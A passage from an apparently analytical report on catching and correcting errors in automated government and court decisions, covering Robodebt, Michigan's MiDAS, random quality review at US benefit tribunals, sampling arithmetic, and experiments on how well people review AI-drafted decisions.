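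This led to a second settlement of $475 million, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People whose money was wrongly taken can choose a fixed $1,750 or have their losses assessed individually. The last individual payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

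Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to save $4.8 billion. In 2023, before the second settlement, the Royal Commission estimated that it had instead cost the government a net $565 million.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and accused people of fraud. Government Technology reports that the agency's computer system, MiDAS, decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and that some of those cases went back to 2007.

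Claimants reported their work weekly, but employers reported wages quarterly. Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $7,800. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so he appears to have hidden a job during the seven weeks when he reported no work. Even if he had worked in those weeks, the wage data could not show whether he had lied or made a mistake, and a fraud finding requires intent.

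Many people learned too late that they had been accused of fraud. Former claimants said in court that the agency had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer used and treated a missed ten-day deadline as grounds for a fraud finding. The state auditor found that the agency had not given the accused proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)).

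After pressure from a member of Congress, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, which neither Germany nor Estonia has done with its payment orders. The agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
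| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier batch, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

Staff checked whether each claimant had been overpaid and, if so, whether the claimant had meant to deceive the agency. They contacted claimants and reviewed documents that had arrived after the original decision. They reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, because the US Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging for this purpose.

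Even after a fraud finding was reversed, the person may still have owed money. The agency says that most people with reversed findings had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. This is hard to reconcile with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases that involved an investigator. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in that report, and without weekly figures the agency often couldn't have known whether it had overpaid anyone.

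The 72% also shows that the investigators had accepted the same calculation as the computer, which is why they didn't catch more errors. Their findings held up better than the computer's, but the agency had not assigned cases to them at random, so the difference may be partly due to the cases they received.

The agency refunded $20.8 million. Later, claimants who had sued received a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

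### What one correct ruling is worth

Michigan's review provides the share of wrong decisions that appeals had caught, a figure that is almost always missing. Appeals had settled 4,955 cases, and the agency later reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong findings (4,955 out of roughly 49,000). Most probably did succeed, since the auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld.

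If the findings had been wrong for thousands of unrelated reasons, there would have been no remedy except more appeals. But they shared a cause. With a correlated error, a single successful appeal can reveal what is wrong with all the other decisions, and such an appeal is very likely to happen. If each wronged person has a probability p of appealing and winning, and n people are affected, then

chance of at least one correct ruling = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

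Robodebt led to 431 rulings, about one for every 1,000 people affected. If each wrong debt has a one in 1,000 chance (p) of being overturned by a ruling, the chance that at least one person has won reaches 99% after about 4,600 wrong debts. About 4,595 of those errors remain if each ruling corrects only its own case, but none remain if the agency applies the first ruling to everybody.

When errors are correlated, they can be corrected even if few people appeal, provided that somebody applies the ruling to the other cases. Nobody did that in Australia. The Royal Commission concluded that individual challenges to debts could not address a failure that ran through the whole system.

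The calculation assumes that at least a few people can see the error. When the evidence is only in a lender's files, as with Estonia's consumer loans, p may be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that a ruling identifies the cause. Carney could point to one line of arithmetic, but if a judge corrects a language model's misreading of a witness statement, the correction doesn't show which other statements the model has misread. The court would have to test the model on similar cases to find out.

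| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | October 2013 |
| First detailed ruling against the method | March 2017, after 20 months | The agency's figures give no date for the first successful appeal |
| End of the automated decisions | November 2019, 32 months after the ruling | August 2015, 22 months after the start |
| Correction of old cases | From 2020 | Complete in August 2017, two years after the end |

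The Australian dates are for the launch of the full scheme and Carney's ruling. Less detailed decisions against averaging began in 2016, so the department had even longer to react than the table shows.

### Carrying a ruling over to other cases

If such decisions had been published, lawyers could have cited Carney's ruling in the next case, tribunal members would have known about it, and journalists could have counted the defeats. Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024. The bill that Kyrou described requires the new tribunal to publish any decision that its president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law.

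The department also had no firm duty to apply a ruling to similar cases. The law required its head to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but for a long time nobody passed them on. When a new head saw a critical ruling by Carney in 2018 and asked whether the department had made an error, the chief lawyer told her it had not.

The new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must consider when similar facts or issues come up. Kyrou believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 with these powers.

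He may be right, but he concedes that a department could still avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle, and the Masterton case suggests that it would do so. Creditors in payment order cases can similarly avoid a ruling by dropping a claim when the debtor objects. A panel's guidance also applies to future cases, so it wouldn't by itself cancel the debts of people who had already paid. To help those people, an agency or court would need a duty to search its old decisions for the same fault and correct them without waiting for anyone to apply.

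### Warning signs that nobody had to act on

Both systems produced figures that should have stopped them, in Australia even before the first appeal.

| Warning sign | What it showed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averages compared with manual figures, 2014 | Just over 95% differed | The department went on developing the scheme |
| Robodebt's pilot, 2015 | About 60% of people didn't respond | Staff drafted a brief for the department's head, and a manager held it back |
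| Robodebt's planned volume | 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 14 times the number that staff used to review | The government counted on the savings |
| MiDAS appeals | Only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld | The auditor reported this six months after the automated decisions had ended |

An alarm on volume is the simplest of these to build. A court could set its software to stop if decisions against debtors suddenly rose to several times their usual number. Fraud findings in Michigan jumped as soon as MiDAS started, according to Boing Boing (2016), a blog that drew on press reports. But a jump can also mean that a system is finding real debts that people had missed, and managers in both places had reasons to assume this. The Australian department measured success by the number of reviews and the money saved. In Michigan, the penalties went into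 a fund that legislators used to balance the state budget.

The alarm would therefore have to go to someone who doesn't benefit from the debts and who can stop the system. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. Two years after the commission's report, the Australian Council of Social Service complained that the government had still not carried out all the recommendations (Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*).

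Checking a random sample of unchallenged debts would detect problems better than tracking volume, because it measures errors directly. But the 2014 comparison was a check of this sort, and the department ignored it. An agency could guard against ignoring such results by setting an error limit before launch. If staff found more than, say, 5% of sampled debts to be wrong, the software would stop issuing new ones until an outside reviewer found the cause.

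## Random checks of decisions in US benefit tribunals

An error limit protects people only if reviewers recognise the errors in the sample they check. American agencies have spot-checked benefit decisions for decades, with very different results. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers approved more than nine in ten of the drafts they checked, but a court sent back most of the decisions that veterans appealed to it. Audits of unemployment insurance, by contrast, find that about 15% of the money is paid in error.

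### A natural experiment at the veterans' board

A veteran who is refused disability benefits can appeal to the Board, which is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs. If the Board also refuses, the veteran can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court can reverse the decision or remand it, which means the Board has to decide the case again. Each Board judge decides 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical file runs to thousands of pages.

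In 1998 the Board introduced a quality review in which a team of experienced staff lawyers read about one in 20 draft decisions, picked at random, before the Board issued them. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce reversals on appeal.

The lawyers read a random sample of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the review improved decisions, fewer of the reviewed ones should have failed in court. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues tested this in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using the Board's records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. They found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. A 5% sample of that many cases is about 30,000 drafts, so the study could have detected even a modest improvement.

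The reviewers' leniency explains much of this. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, the team identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate for the same decisions. If the team objects to six drafts in 100 and the judges correct all six, the other 94 still go out unchanged, with whatever faults the team missed, so the review can hardly affect what happens in court.

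The experiment compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, so it can't show whether the programme made judges more careful in general. A judge who feared a memo would have had reason to take care with every draft, since any of them might be picked. That care would have improved both groups of decisions equally.

Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme mainly to reassure Congress. A low error count served that purpose, which a stricter review would have undermined. David Ames, who ran the review office before becoming one of the researchers, told Stanford News that he had come to suspect "our work was not benefiting veterans" (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System*, 2019).

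### Why the two accuracy figures differ

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the same programme in *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023). This table combines its findings with the researchers' figures.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions without an error, by the Board's count | 2018 | 94% |
| The same, for appeals under a newer procedure | 2022 | 91.9% |
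| Appealed decisions that the court sent back at least in part | 2019–2022 | Over 80% |
| Appealed decisions that the court reversed or sent back although the reviewers had found no error | 2003–2016 | About 75% |

Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and a remand often concerns the explanation rather than the result, so the last two rows don't show that four-fifths of the Board's decisions are wrong. Suppose a veteran says he hurt his knee in a parachute jump, and the Board rejects his claim without explaining why it doesn't believe the friend who saw him land. The court will probably send the case back, and the Board may reject the claim again with a better explanation. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand are of this kind.

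Board officials say that the standard for an adequate explanation is subjective, and that many cases are sent back through mediation without a judge reviewing them. But the department's own lawyers have to agree to those remands, and court officials say the lawyers generally acknowledge an error or a need for more information, so the court can't be the only source of the problem.

The 94% accuracy rate is hard to reconcile with the court sending back 80% of the decisions that veterans appeal. Suppose veterans appeal 100 of every 1,000 decisions (an invented figure) and the court sends back 80. An accuracy rate of 94% allows only 60 flawed decisions in the 1,000, so the court would already have found more than that, even if the other 900 were perfect. If veterans appealed only 50, the court would send back 40, and both figures could be true, but only if the 950 decisions that nobody appealed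 included just 20 flawed ones.

*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) reports that errors were about as common in decisions that nobody appealed as in decisions overall. This is evidence against treating the lack of an appeal as a sign that the Board of Veterans' Appeals decided correctly. It doesn't prove that appealed decisions are a fair sample, because if most decisions go unappealed, the unappealed decisions make up most of the overall group they are compared with.

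Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as an error. In 2002 GAO noted that the Board's accuracy for 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87% if it had not counted mistakes of format, which would not cause the court to reverse or remand a decision. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the higher figure would not mean that decisions had improved.

### What happens after the reviewers find an error

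By 2022 the reviewers were looking only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". They worked from checklists, and a majority of the team, plus its chief, had to agree before they could send a judge a memo. Judges could ignore these memos, and the Board kept no record of how many did, so it couldn't tell whether veterans received corrected or faulty decisions.

In the 2022 fiscal year, the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer procedure (8.1%). Curda estimates from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions contained at least one error by the Board's definition before any corrections. The most common error in recent years was unnecessarily sending a case back to the first-level office, which makes the veteran wait longer without resolving the case.

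One official at the Board calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

The Board has since fixed some of this. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page with later updates, describes a written procedure from December 2024 under which a second official certifies the calculation. The Board now calls the "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate", which describes it better. Judges have ten days to say whether they will correct an error, and officials report that most agree to correct it. This is progress, though the Board counts corrections by what judges say they have done or will do.

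By March 2025 the Board had still not produced a plan to study why the same errors and remands recur. It also rejected GAO's advice to study whether its judges decide similar cases alike, because it considered such a study a threat to their independence. In 2026 CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, said the court returns about 80% of the decisions it reviews, so there is no sign yet that the changes have affected the court's rulings.

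### Audits of unemployment benefits

The unemployment audits, called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, are closer to what a court would need for payment orders, because auditors check whether the amount was right. The Department of Labor bases its national estimates on a random sample of payments from the three largest permanent programmes. It counts any payment that the law did not allow or that was for the wrong amount, including underpayments.

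The improper payment rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 14.9%, or about $5.6 billion, according to Miller (2026) in the Federal News Network article *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*. That implies total payments of roughly $38 billion. The department wants to reduce the rate to 9.9% in 2026, a cut of a third.

These figures can't be compared directly with the Board's 8.1%, which counts decisions rather than dollars and defines an error differently. Comparing states with each other is also difficult, because the department warns that states with strict or complicated rules tend to have higher rates. A state could therefore lower its rate by simplifying its law, without changing how its staff work.

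A sample can also reveal errors only in the kinds of decisions it includes. Auditors who checked only payments would miss claims that the state had wrongly denied. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) therefore requires states to complete samples of denied claims too. Michigan's automated fraud findings were new accusations about benefits people had already received, so audits of new payments and ordinary denials would probably have missed many of them. A court checking its payment orders would similarly have to decide whether to include rejected applications and claims that creditors dropped after an objection.

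The way cases are chosen for review can also bias decisions. In the early 1980s the Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability programme, concentrated its reviews on judges especially inclined to grant benefits. A federal court criticised its "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates". A judge who knows that only generous decisions are reviewed can avoid review by refusing more claims.

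### Software that flags faults in draft decisions

The Social Security Administration has since built a program, Insight, that can check any draft decision, not just a sample. About 1,500 judges hear disability claims there, and support staff often write the first draft from the judge's instructions. Insight compares the draft with data about the claimant. It uses both fixed rules and machine learning to look for roughly 30 kinds of problem (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, 2022). Staff who handle appeals have had it since late 2017, and those at the hearing offices since late 2018.

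Insight's simpler checks can detect a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, which would have caught the Quebec arbitrator's error, and compare an age-related rule with the claimant's date of birth. A harder one checks for contradictions, such as a finding that a claimant can't stand for long but could still do a job that involves standing all day. Insight doesn't decide anything or recommend a remedy, and its screen displays a reminder to staff to treat a flag as a starting point.

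The agency could build these checks because it had spent years classifying its mistakes. Its appeals body had identified about 2,000 possible types of decision and 156 types of error. When many judges made the same error, the cause was sometimes an ambiguous rule, which the agency could then rewrite.

Internal studies linked Insight to better drafts and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations have been limited. Nobody seems to have randomly given the program to some staff and withheld it from others, as the veterans' board unintentionally did with its reviewers. The improvements may therefore have occurred because the offices that used Insight more were better run.

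Ho and colleagues reported in 2021 that Insight worked from the text of the draft and not from the claimant's medical records. It would therefore miss a misreported X-ray if the draft was otherwise consistent, and a language model can easily write such a draft. Insight's flags also cover only known types of error, so they can't provide an error rate for the whole system or reveal a fault that nobody has thought of. A large enough random sample can do both.

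### What a sample of 300 can show

Suppose a court issues 100,000 payment orders and a reviewer compares 300 of them, chosen at random, with the creditors' invoices. All 300 turn out to be correct. If the share of wrong orders is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If 1% of orders contained errors, a random sample of 300 would have none about 4.9% of the time, and a higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. A court that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. The total number of orders hardly matters, so 300 checks would support nearly the same conclusion about a million orders as about 100,000.

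A limit of 1% still leaves room for nearly 1,000 wrong orders. At 600 euros each, that would be almost 600,000 euros.

The sample is much worse at finding a rare fault. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, the chance of drawing at least one such order is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

So the reviewer will miss the fault about three times in four, although it affects 100 people. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the affected orders, the court would need to sample about 3,000.

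A sample of 300 cases is enough to reveal a large problem. The AP (2012) reported on a Senate staff review of 300 disability cases, in which more than a quarter of the decisions to award benefits had not dealt properly with weak or contradictory evidence. If 75 cases in a random sample of 300 are faulty, the true share probably lies between 20% and 30%, which is precise enough to show that something is wrong.

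All of this assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. Judged against the court's decisions, the veterans' board's team recognised only one in six. A reviewer who misses that many can find no errors in a sample of 300 even when nearly 6% of all decisions are wrong. Checking more cases would make the reported error rate more precise, but that rate would still be only about one-sixth of the true one.

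Regular checks improve the odds. If the court draws 300 orders every month, it has a 97% chance of meeting the one-in-1,000 fault at least once within a year. The number of people affected before then depends on the share of decisions the court checks (f) and the share of faulty ones the reviewer recognises (d):

average number of faulty decisions up to the first one caught = 1 ÷ (f × d).

If a court randomly checks 5% of its decisions and the reviewer recognises every error, the first faulty decision it catches will be, on average, the 20th one made. If the reviewer recognises only one error in six, it will be the 120th. If the errors are correlated, the court can use the first one it catches to find all the others.

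### Sampling by risk group

A court can improve on a simple random sample if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose the first address failed for 2% of debtors and the creditor supplied another. In this group, 5% of the orders are wrong because they went to a stranger, and no other orders are wrong, so the overall error rate is again one in 1,000. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about six orders from the group, but the reviewer can deliberately take more. The last column shows the results if the guess is mistaken and the same number of wrong orders lies outside the group.

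| How the reviewer divides 300 checks | Chance of finding the fault if it is in the group | Chance if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random, about 6 from the group | 26% | 26% |
| 60 from the group, 240 from the rest | 95% | 22% |
| 150 from the group, 150 from the rest | Over 99.9% | 14% |

Moving about 54 checks into the group raises the chance from 26% to 95%, and a wrong guess loses only four percentage points. Moving half of all the checks gains little more, and the loss from a wrong guess is much larger. Objections and appeals can help a court choose the groups, since it has good reason to check a creditor or type of claim that draws many of them.

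The reviewer must then correct for the uneven sample. In the second row, three of the 60 orders from the group would typically be wrong, and none of the other 240. Three out of 300 is 1%, ten times the true rate. To get the true rate, the reviewer weights each part's error rate by its share of all orders: 2% × 5% + 98% × 0% = 0.1%.

GAO found two mistakes in how the Department of Veterans Affairs sampled claims to check their accuracy. The department sampled the same number of claims from each regional office, regardless of workload, and didn't adjust the national accuracy figure for this. It also reviewed about 39% more claims than it needed for the precision it wanted, which took staff away from targeted reviews.

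### What makes a check informative

The veterans' board selected decisions at random and had able reviewers and a large enough sample, but the public still learned very little from its check. One problem is that the reviewers started from the judge's draft. Someone who reads a finished decision tends to ask whether it is acceptable, not what the right answer would have been. The same problem arises when a person reviews every draft that an AI writes. A reviewer who decides the case from the file alone and then compares the results can't be influenced by the first decision. The Social Security Administration took a similar precaution when it used a model to predict which claims would succeed. It moved likely successes up the queue but didn't show the predictions to the people deciding those claims.

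Blind review costs more, and a disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong. Two judges in the same Social Security hearing office, with similar claimants, granted 89% and 19% of claims. If one had reviewed the other's cases blind, they would have disagreed on most of them. A court would need a third person to settle these disagreements. Disagreement is less of a problem for payment orders, because two people with the same invoice and bank statement will usually agree on what the debtor owes.

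The standard has to be stricter than "not clearly wrong", or reviewers will pass the decisions that need a closer look, but not so strict that they count every difference of opinion as an error. Reviewers could record separately whether a decision was defensible and whether they would have made it themselves. In their 2021 report, Ho and colleagues suggest that an agency should reconsider how it reviews decisions if the court sends back approved ones as often as unreviewed ones, as happened for years with the veterans' board.

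An agency should also publish the standard. MeriTalk reports that in 2026 the veterans' department said its claims processing, a stage before the Board, had reached 94.02% accuracy, and that officials credited automation with faster and better work. Outsiders can't interpret that figure unless they know what counts as an error.

Reviewers need the evidence as well as the decision. This would be the biggest change for payment orders, because reviewers would have to get the invoice from the creditor and sometimes ask the debtor what happened. Some debtors wouldn't answer, and the court should report those cases separately instead of counting them as correct.

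Finally, something has to happen when a reviewer finds a fault. A memo that the judge can ignore is a weak response, but forcing the judge to change the decision would interfere with judicial independence. Software has no such independence to protect, so a court can stop using it. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says that quality assurance is not mainly meant to correct individual cases (ACUS 2021). That is right, but the court should still cancel any wrong order against a debtor that turns up in the sample.

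Reviewers from outside the agency are more independent but know less about the work, while insiders may have to judge a colleague or a future boss. Ho and colleagues propose that agencies publish anonymised data on which decisions they reviewed and what they found. Outsiders could then recheck some of those decisions, which would make it safer to use insiders as reviewers.

Courts rarely make such checks. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process should cover how courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, not only the opportunities they give to people able to use them. The checks need not require many staff. If checking a payment order against its invoice took half an hour on average, 300 checks a month would take 150 hours, which is about one full-time employee's work.

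## Experiments on people who review AI drafts

A random sample leaves most decisions unread, so some institutions require a person to approve every one. The English judiciary wants a judge to verify each AI output, and the American Arbitration Association requires a human to sign each of its AI arbitrator's awards. In experiments with planted mistakes, reviewers mostly caught fewer than half. Law students who checked real default judgments from Los Angeles did better, and an AI assistant that showed them the evidence improved their work further.

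### Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that people can't do what the rules expect of them, so a human reviewer doesn't protect the public from a bad algorithm. He also argued that the rules do harm, because officials who rely on the reviewer scrutinize the algorithm less. An agency can then adopt a flawed system and escape responsibility for the results by pointing to the reviewer.

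Experiments can test the claim about people's abilities. The claim about agencies largely depends on the first, since trusting a reviewer is a mistake only if the reviewer misses many errors.

### What share of mistakes reviewers catch

One cause of automation bias is that people who get a machine's answer often stop looking for other information. Another is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on prescribing software in which wrong warnings about a drug raised prescribing errors by 57%.

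Studies in several fields have measured how often people notice that an AI is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes one by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers got answers to simple questions, such as those about vaccination schedules. Agudo and colleagues asked laypeople to judge criminal suspects.

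| Reviewers | What the AI produced | Wrong outputs they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Messages to patients | A quarter to a third |
| 150 laypeople | Ratings of a suspect's guilt | 34% to 43% |
| Community health workers | Answers to health questions | 41% |
| Teaching experts | Ratings of videos | 44% |

"Caught" means something slightly different in each row. Health workers caught an error if they didn't follow the wrong answer, while laypeople had to replace a wrong rating with the right one. None of these reviewers was a judge, and judges may be more careful. But the experiments were easier than real work in one respect, because reviewers saw mistakes often. About a quarter of the video ratings and a third of the guilt ratings were wrong. If only one draft in 50 is wrong, a reviewer will approve dozens of good ones in a row and probably become less alert.

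The physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors. *From Process to Evidence* therefore slightly overstates the difficulty when it argues that a reviewer can find a missing precedent or fact only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft points to it. A doctor who knows what a good reply should contain can notice that something is missing, and a checklist can help a court clerk do the same. But neither that knowledge nor a checklist would help a reviewer notice that the AI left out an unexpected fact on page 40 of the case file.

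### Seeing the machine's answer first

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people review better if they must decide before seeing the AI's answer. Each participant read witness statements about three suspects and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The supposed AI gave sound advice on the first two suspects and contradicted the witnesses on the third. One group saw the AI's rating first, and the other had to give its own rating before seeing it.

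Of the people who judged first, 66% got the third suspect right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the rating and could confirm or change it. At that step, 43% of them ended with the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, and this difference may be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright, while 67 settled on "medium". In a money dispute, this would be like an arbitrator awarding the joiner $15,000 when the documents support his full $30,000 claim and the draft awards him nothing. The decision would look like independent judgment because the arbitrator changed the draft.

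A second experiment used 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. When every witness pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong AI rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who judged first. So the wrong rating still influenced them, but on average they leaned clearly towards innocence.

Seeing the AI's answer first helped when it was right. In the first experiment, 63% of that group judged both of the other suspects correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. Whether the advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right:

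accuracy with AI = a × r + (1 − a) × w,

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, r is the reviewer's accuracy in those cases, and w is the reviewer's accuracy in the rest. If a participant's answers on the first two suspects were independent of each other, r was about 80% (0.8 × 0.8 is roughly 63%). With w at 37% and an AI that is right two times in three, overall accuracy comes to about 65%, barely better than the 62% or so that people managed alone. An AI that was right nine times in ten would raise it to 75%, even if reviewers were no better at catching its mistakes. Overall accuracy can thus improve while the human check remains as weak as before.

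### Default judgments in Los Angeles

The best evidence for human review comes from the kind of case where nobody defends the claim. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year and have about four minutes to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

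Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had given judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required the creditor to amend the claim. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on these grounds, although six had a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment.

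The researchers then built an assistant with a language model. For each requirement, it searches the file, copies relevant quotes and checks that they appear there. After this check, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The user can open the original page with the quote highlighted.

To test the assistant, researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training each and had each of them review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. They gave the assistant to some of the students, chosen at random. They didn't plant any errors, because the files contained enough real ones.

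| Defect in the creditor's claim | Reviews with this defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needed an amended claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The first row amounts to eight defects against nine. Only the second row shows much improvement, and that improvement is only six reviews. The stronger result is that across all requirements, defective or not, students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. Much of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer good claims. The assisted students sometimes followed wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and on most requirements they were more accurate than either the AI or the students working alone.

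The assistant probably worked because it made checking much quicker than searching. A typical file has about 55 pages, and finding the date of the last payment can take minutes, whereas confirming it on a highlighted line takes seconds. A recommendation about which of two people is telling the truth can't be confirmed by reading a highlighted line. The format of the help also matters in other tasks. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the law it broke. When the AI was wrong, those with "evaluative" help chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than those with a conventional explanation. Evaluative help usually gives evidence for and against several answers, while a conventional explanation gives reasons for one.

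The students without AI also did better than the court. They had a checklist and more time, so a court could get some of the improvement without buying software. Students still often missed problems with addresses. In 19 reviews, the creditor had not properly documented the debtor's address, and students caught 13 of these without AI and 12 with it.

The study lasted one four-hour session and its participants were new to the work, so it can't show whether they would have kept opening the highlighted pages after six months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

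### Overrides that make decisions worse

A reviewer can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. This seems to have happened in Los Angeles on the requirement that the creditor not ask for more in the final request than in the original complaint. The AI alone was right in 93% of reviews, and students using it were right in 91%. The difference is only a few reviews, but it means that when students disagreed with the AI on this requirement, they were wrong more often than right.

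The risk grows as the AI gets better. The teaching experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the correct ratings. Apply those rates to 1,000 draft decisions of which 50 are wrong, and assume that reviewers reverse every draft they disagree with. They correct 22 and spoil 95, which leaves 123 wrong decisions instead of 50. In general, reversing drafts helps only if

share of drafts wrong > f ÷ (c + f),

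where c is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch and f the share of correct drafts that they mistakenly reject. With these figures the limit is about 19%. A court could avoid most of the damage by sending disputed drafts to a second person, who would have 117 cases to look at instead of 1,000.

Criminal courts have the longest experience with judges who override software. Many American judges get a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, *Man and Machine* (2026), found that judges often override these estimates, so the tools have had modest effects at most. Some judges do better than the tool and others do worse. A judge may have information that the software lacks, such as how a defendant expressed remorse, but may also be influenced by tiredness or the defendant's manner. Researchers have little evidence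 on when overrides help, so a high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is good.

### Judges using AI at work

The largest experiment with working judges is *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. The experiment didn't plant any errors. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At median exposure, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. Appeals fell slightly.

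As in British Columbia, fewer appeals are weak evidence of quality. The more useful finding is that the training steered judges towards improving and summarising text, and away from open questions about the law, where a wrong answer is harder to notice. A judge who asks for a clearer version of his own paragraph can easily tell whether the meaning has changed.

The Los Angeles court began testing an AI assistant called Learned Hand in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). Riverside County gave it to seven attorneys, mainly for research memos. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) adds that the software can use samples of a judge's writing. That may make a draft harder to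 doubt. One of the health workers said that an unusually official style had made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew.

Litigants learn very little about the courts' tests of the AI tool. Both courts' policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a document entirely, so a judge who edits an AI draft need not mention it. Neither court would say whether litigants knew it was testing the tool on their cases. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also allows live cases.

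Neither court has published an error rate. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but hasn't released results. Los Angeles evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but hasn't described a measurable standard. Riverside has no set criteria for expanding its use of the tool. This fits Green's worry that people demand less of a machine when a human is in charge. The contract also allows use on some criminal motions, which are not low-stakes.

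The Los Angeles court could conveniently test the AI on motions it has already decided, by comparing the AI's drafts with the judges' rulings. But the audit of the court's default judgments showed that past rulings are an unreliable guide to the correct answer. For that reason, Worledge and colleagues had three people label each requirement from scratch. The court would need to do something similar, at least for the motions on which the judge and the AI disagree.

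### A judge with 1,000 recommendations

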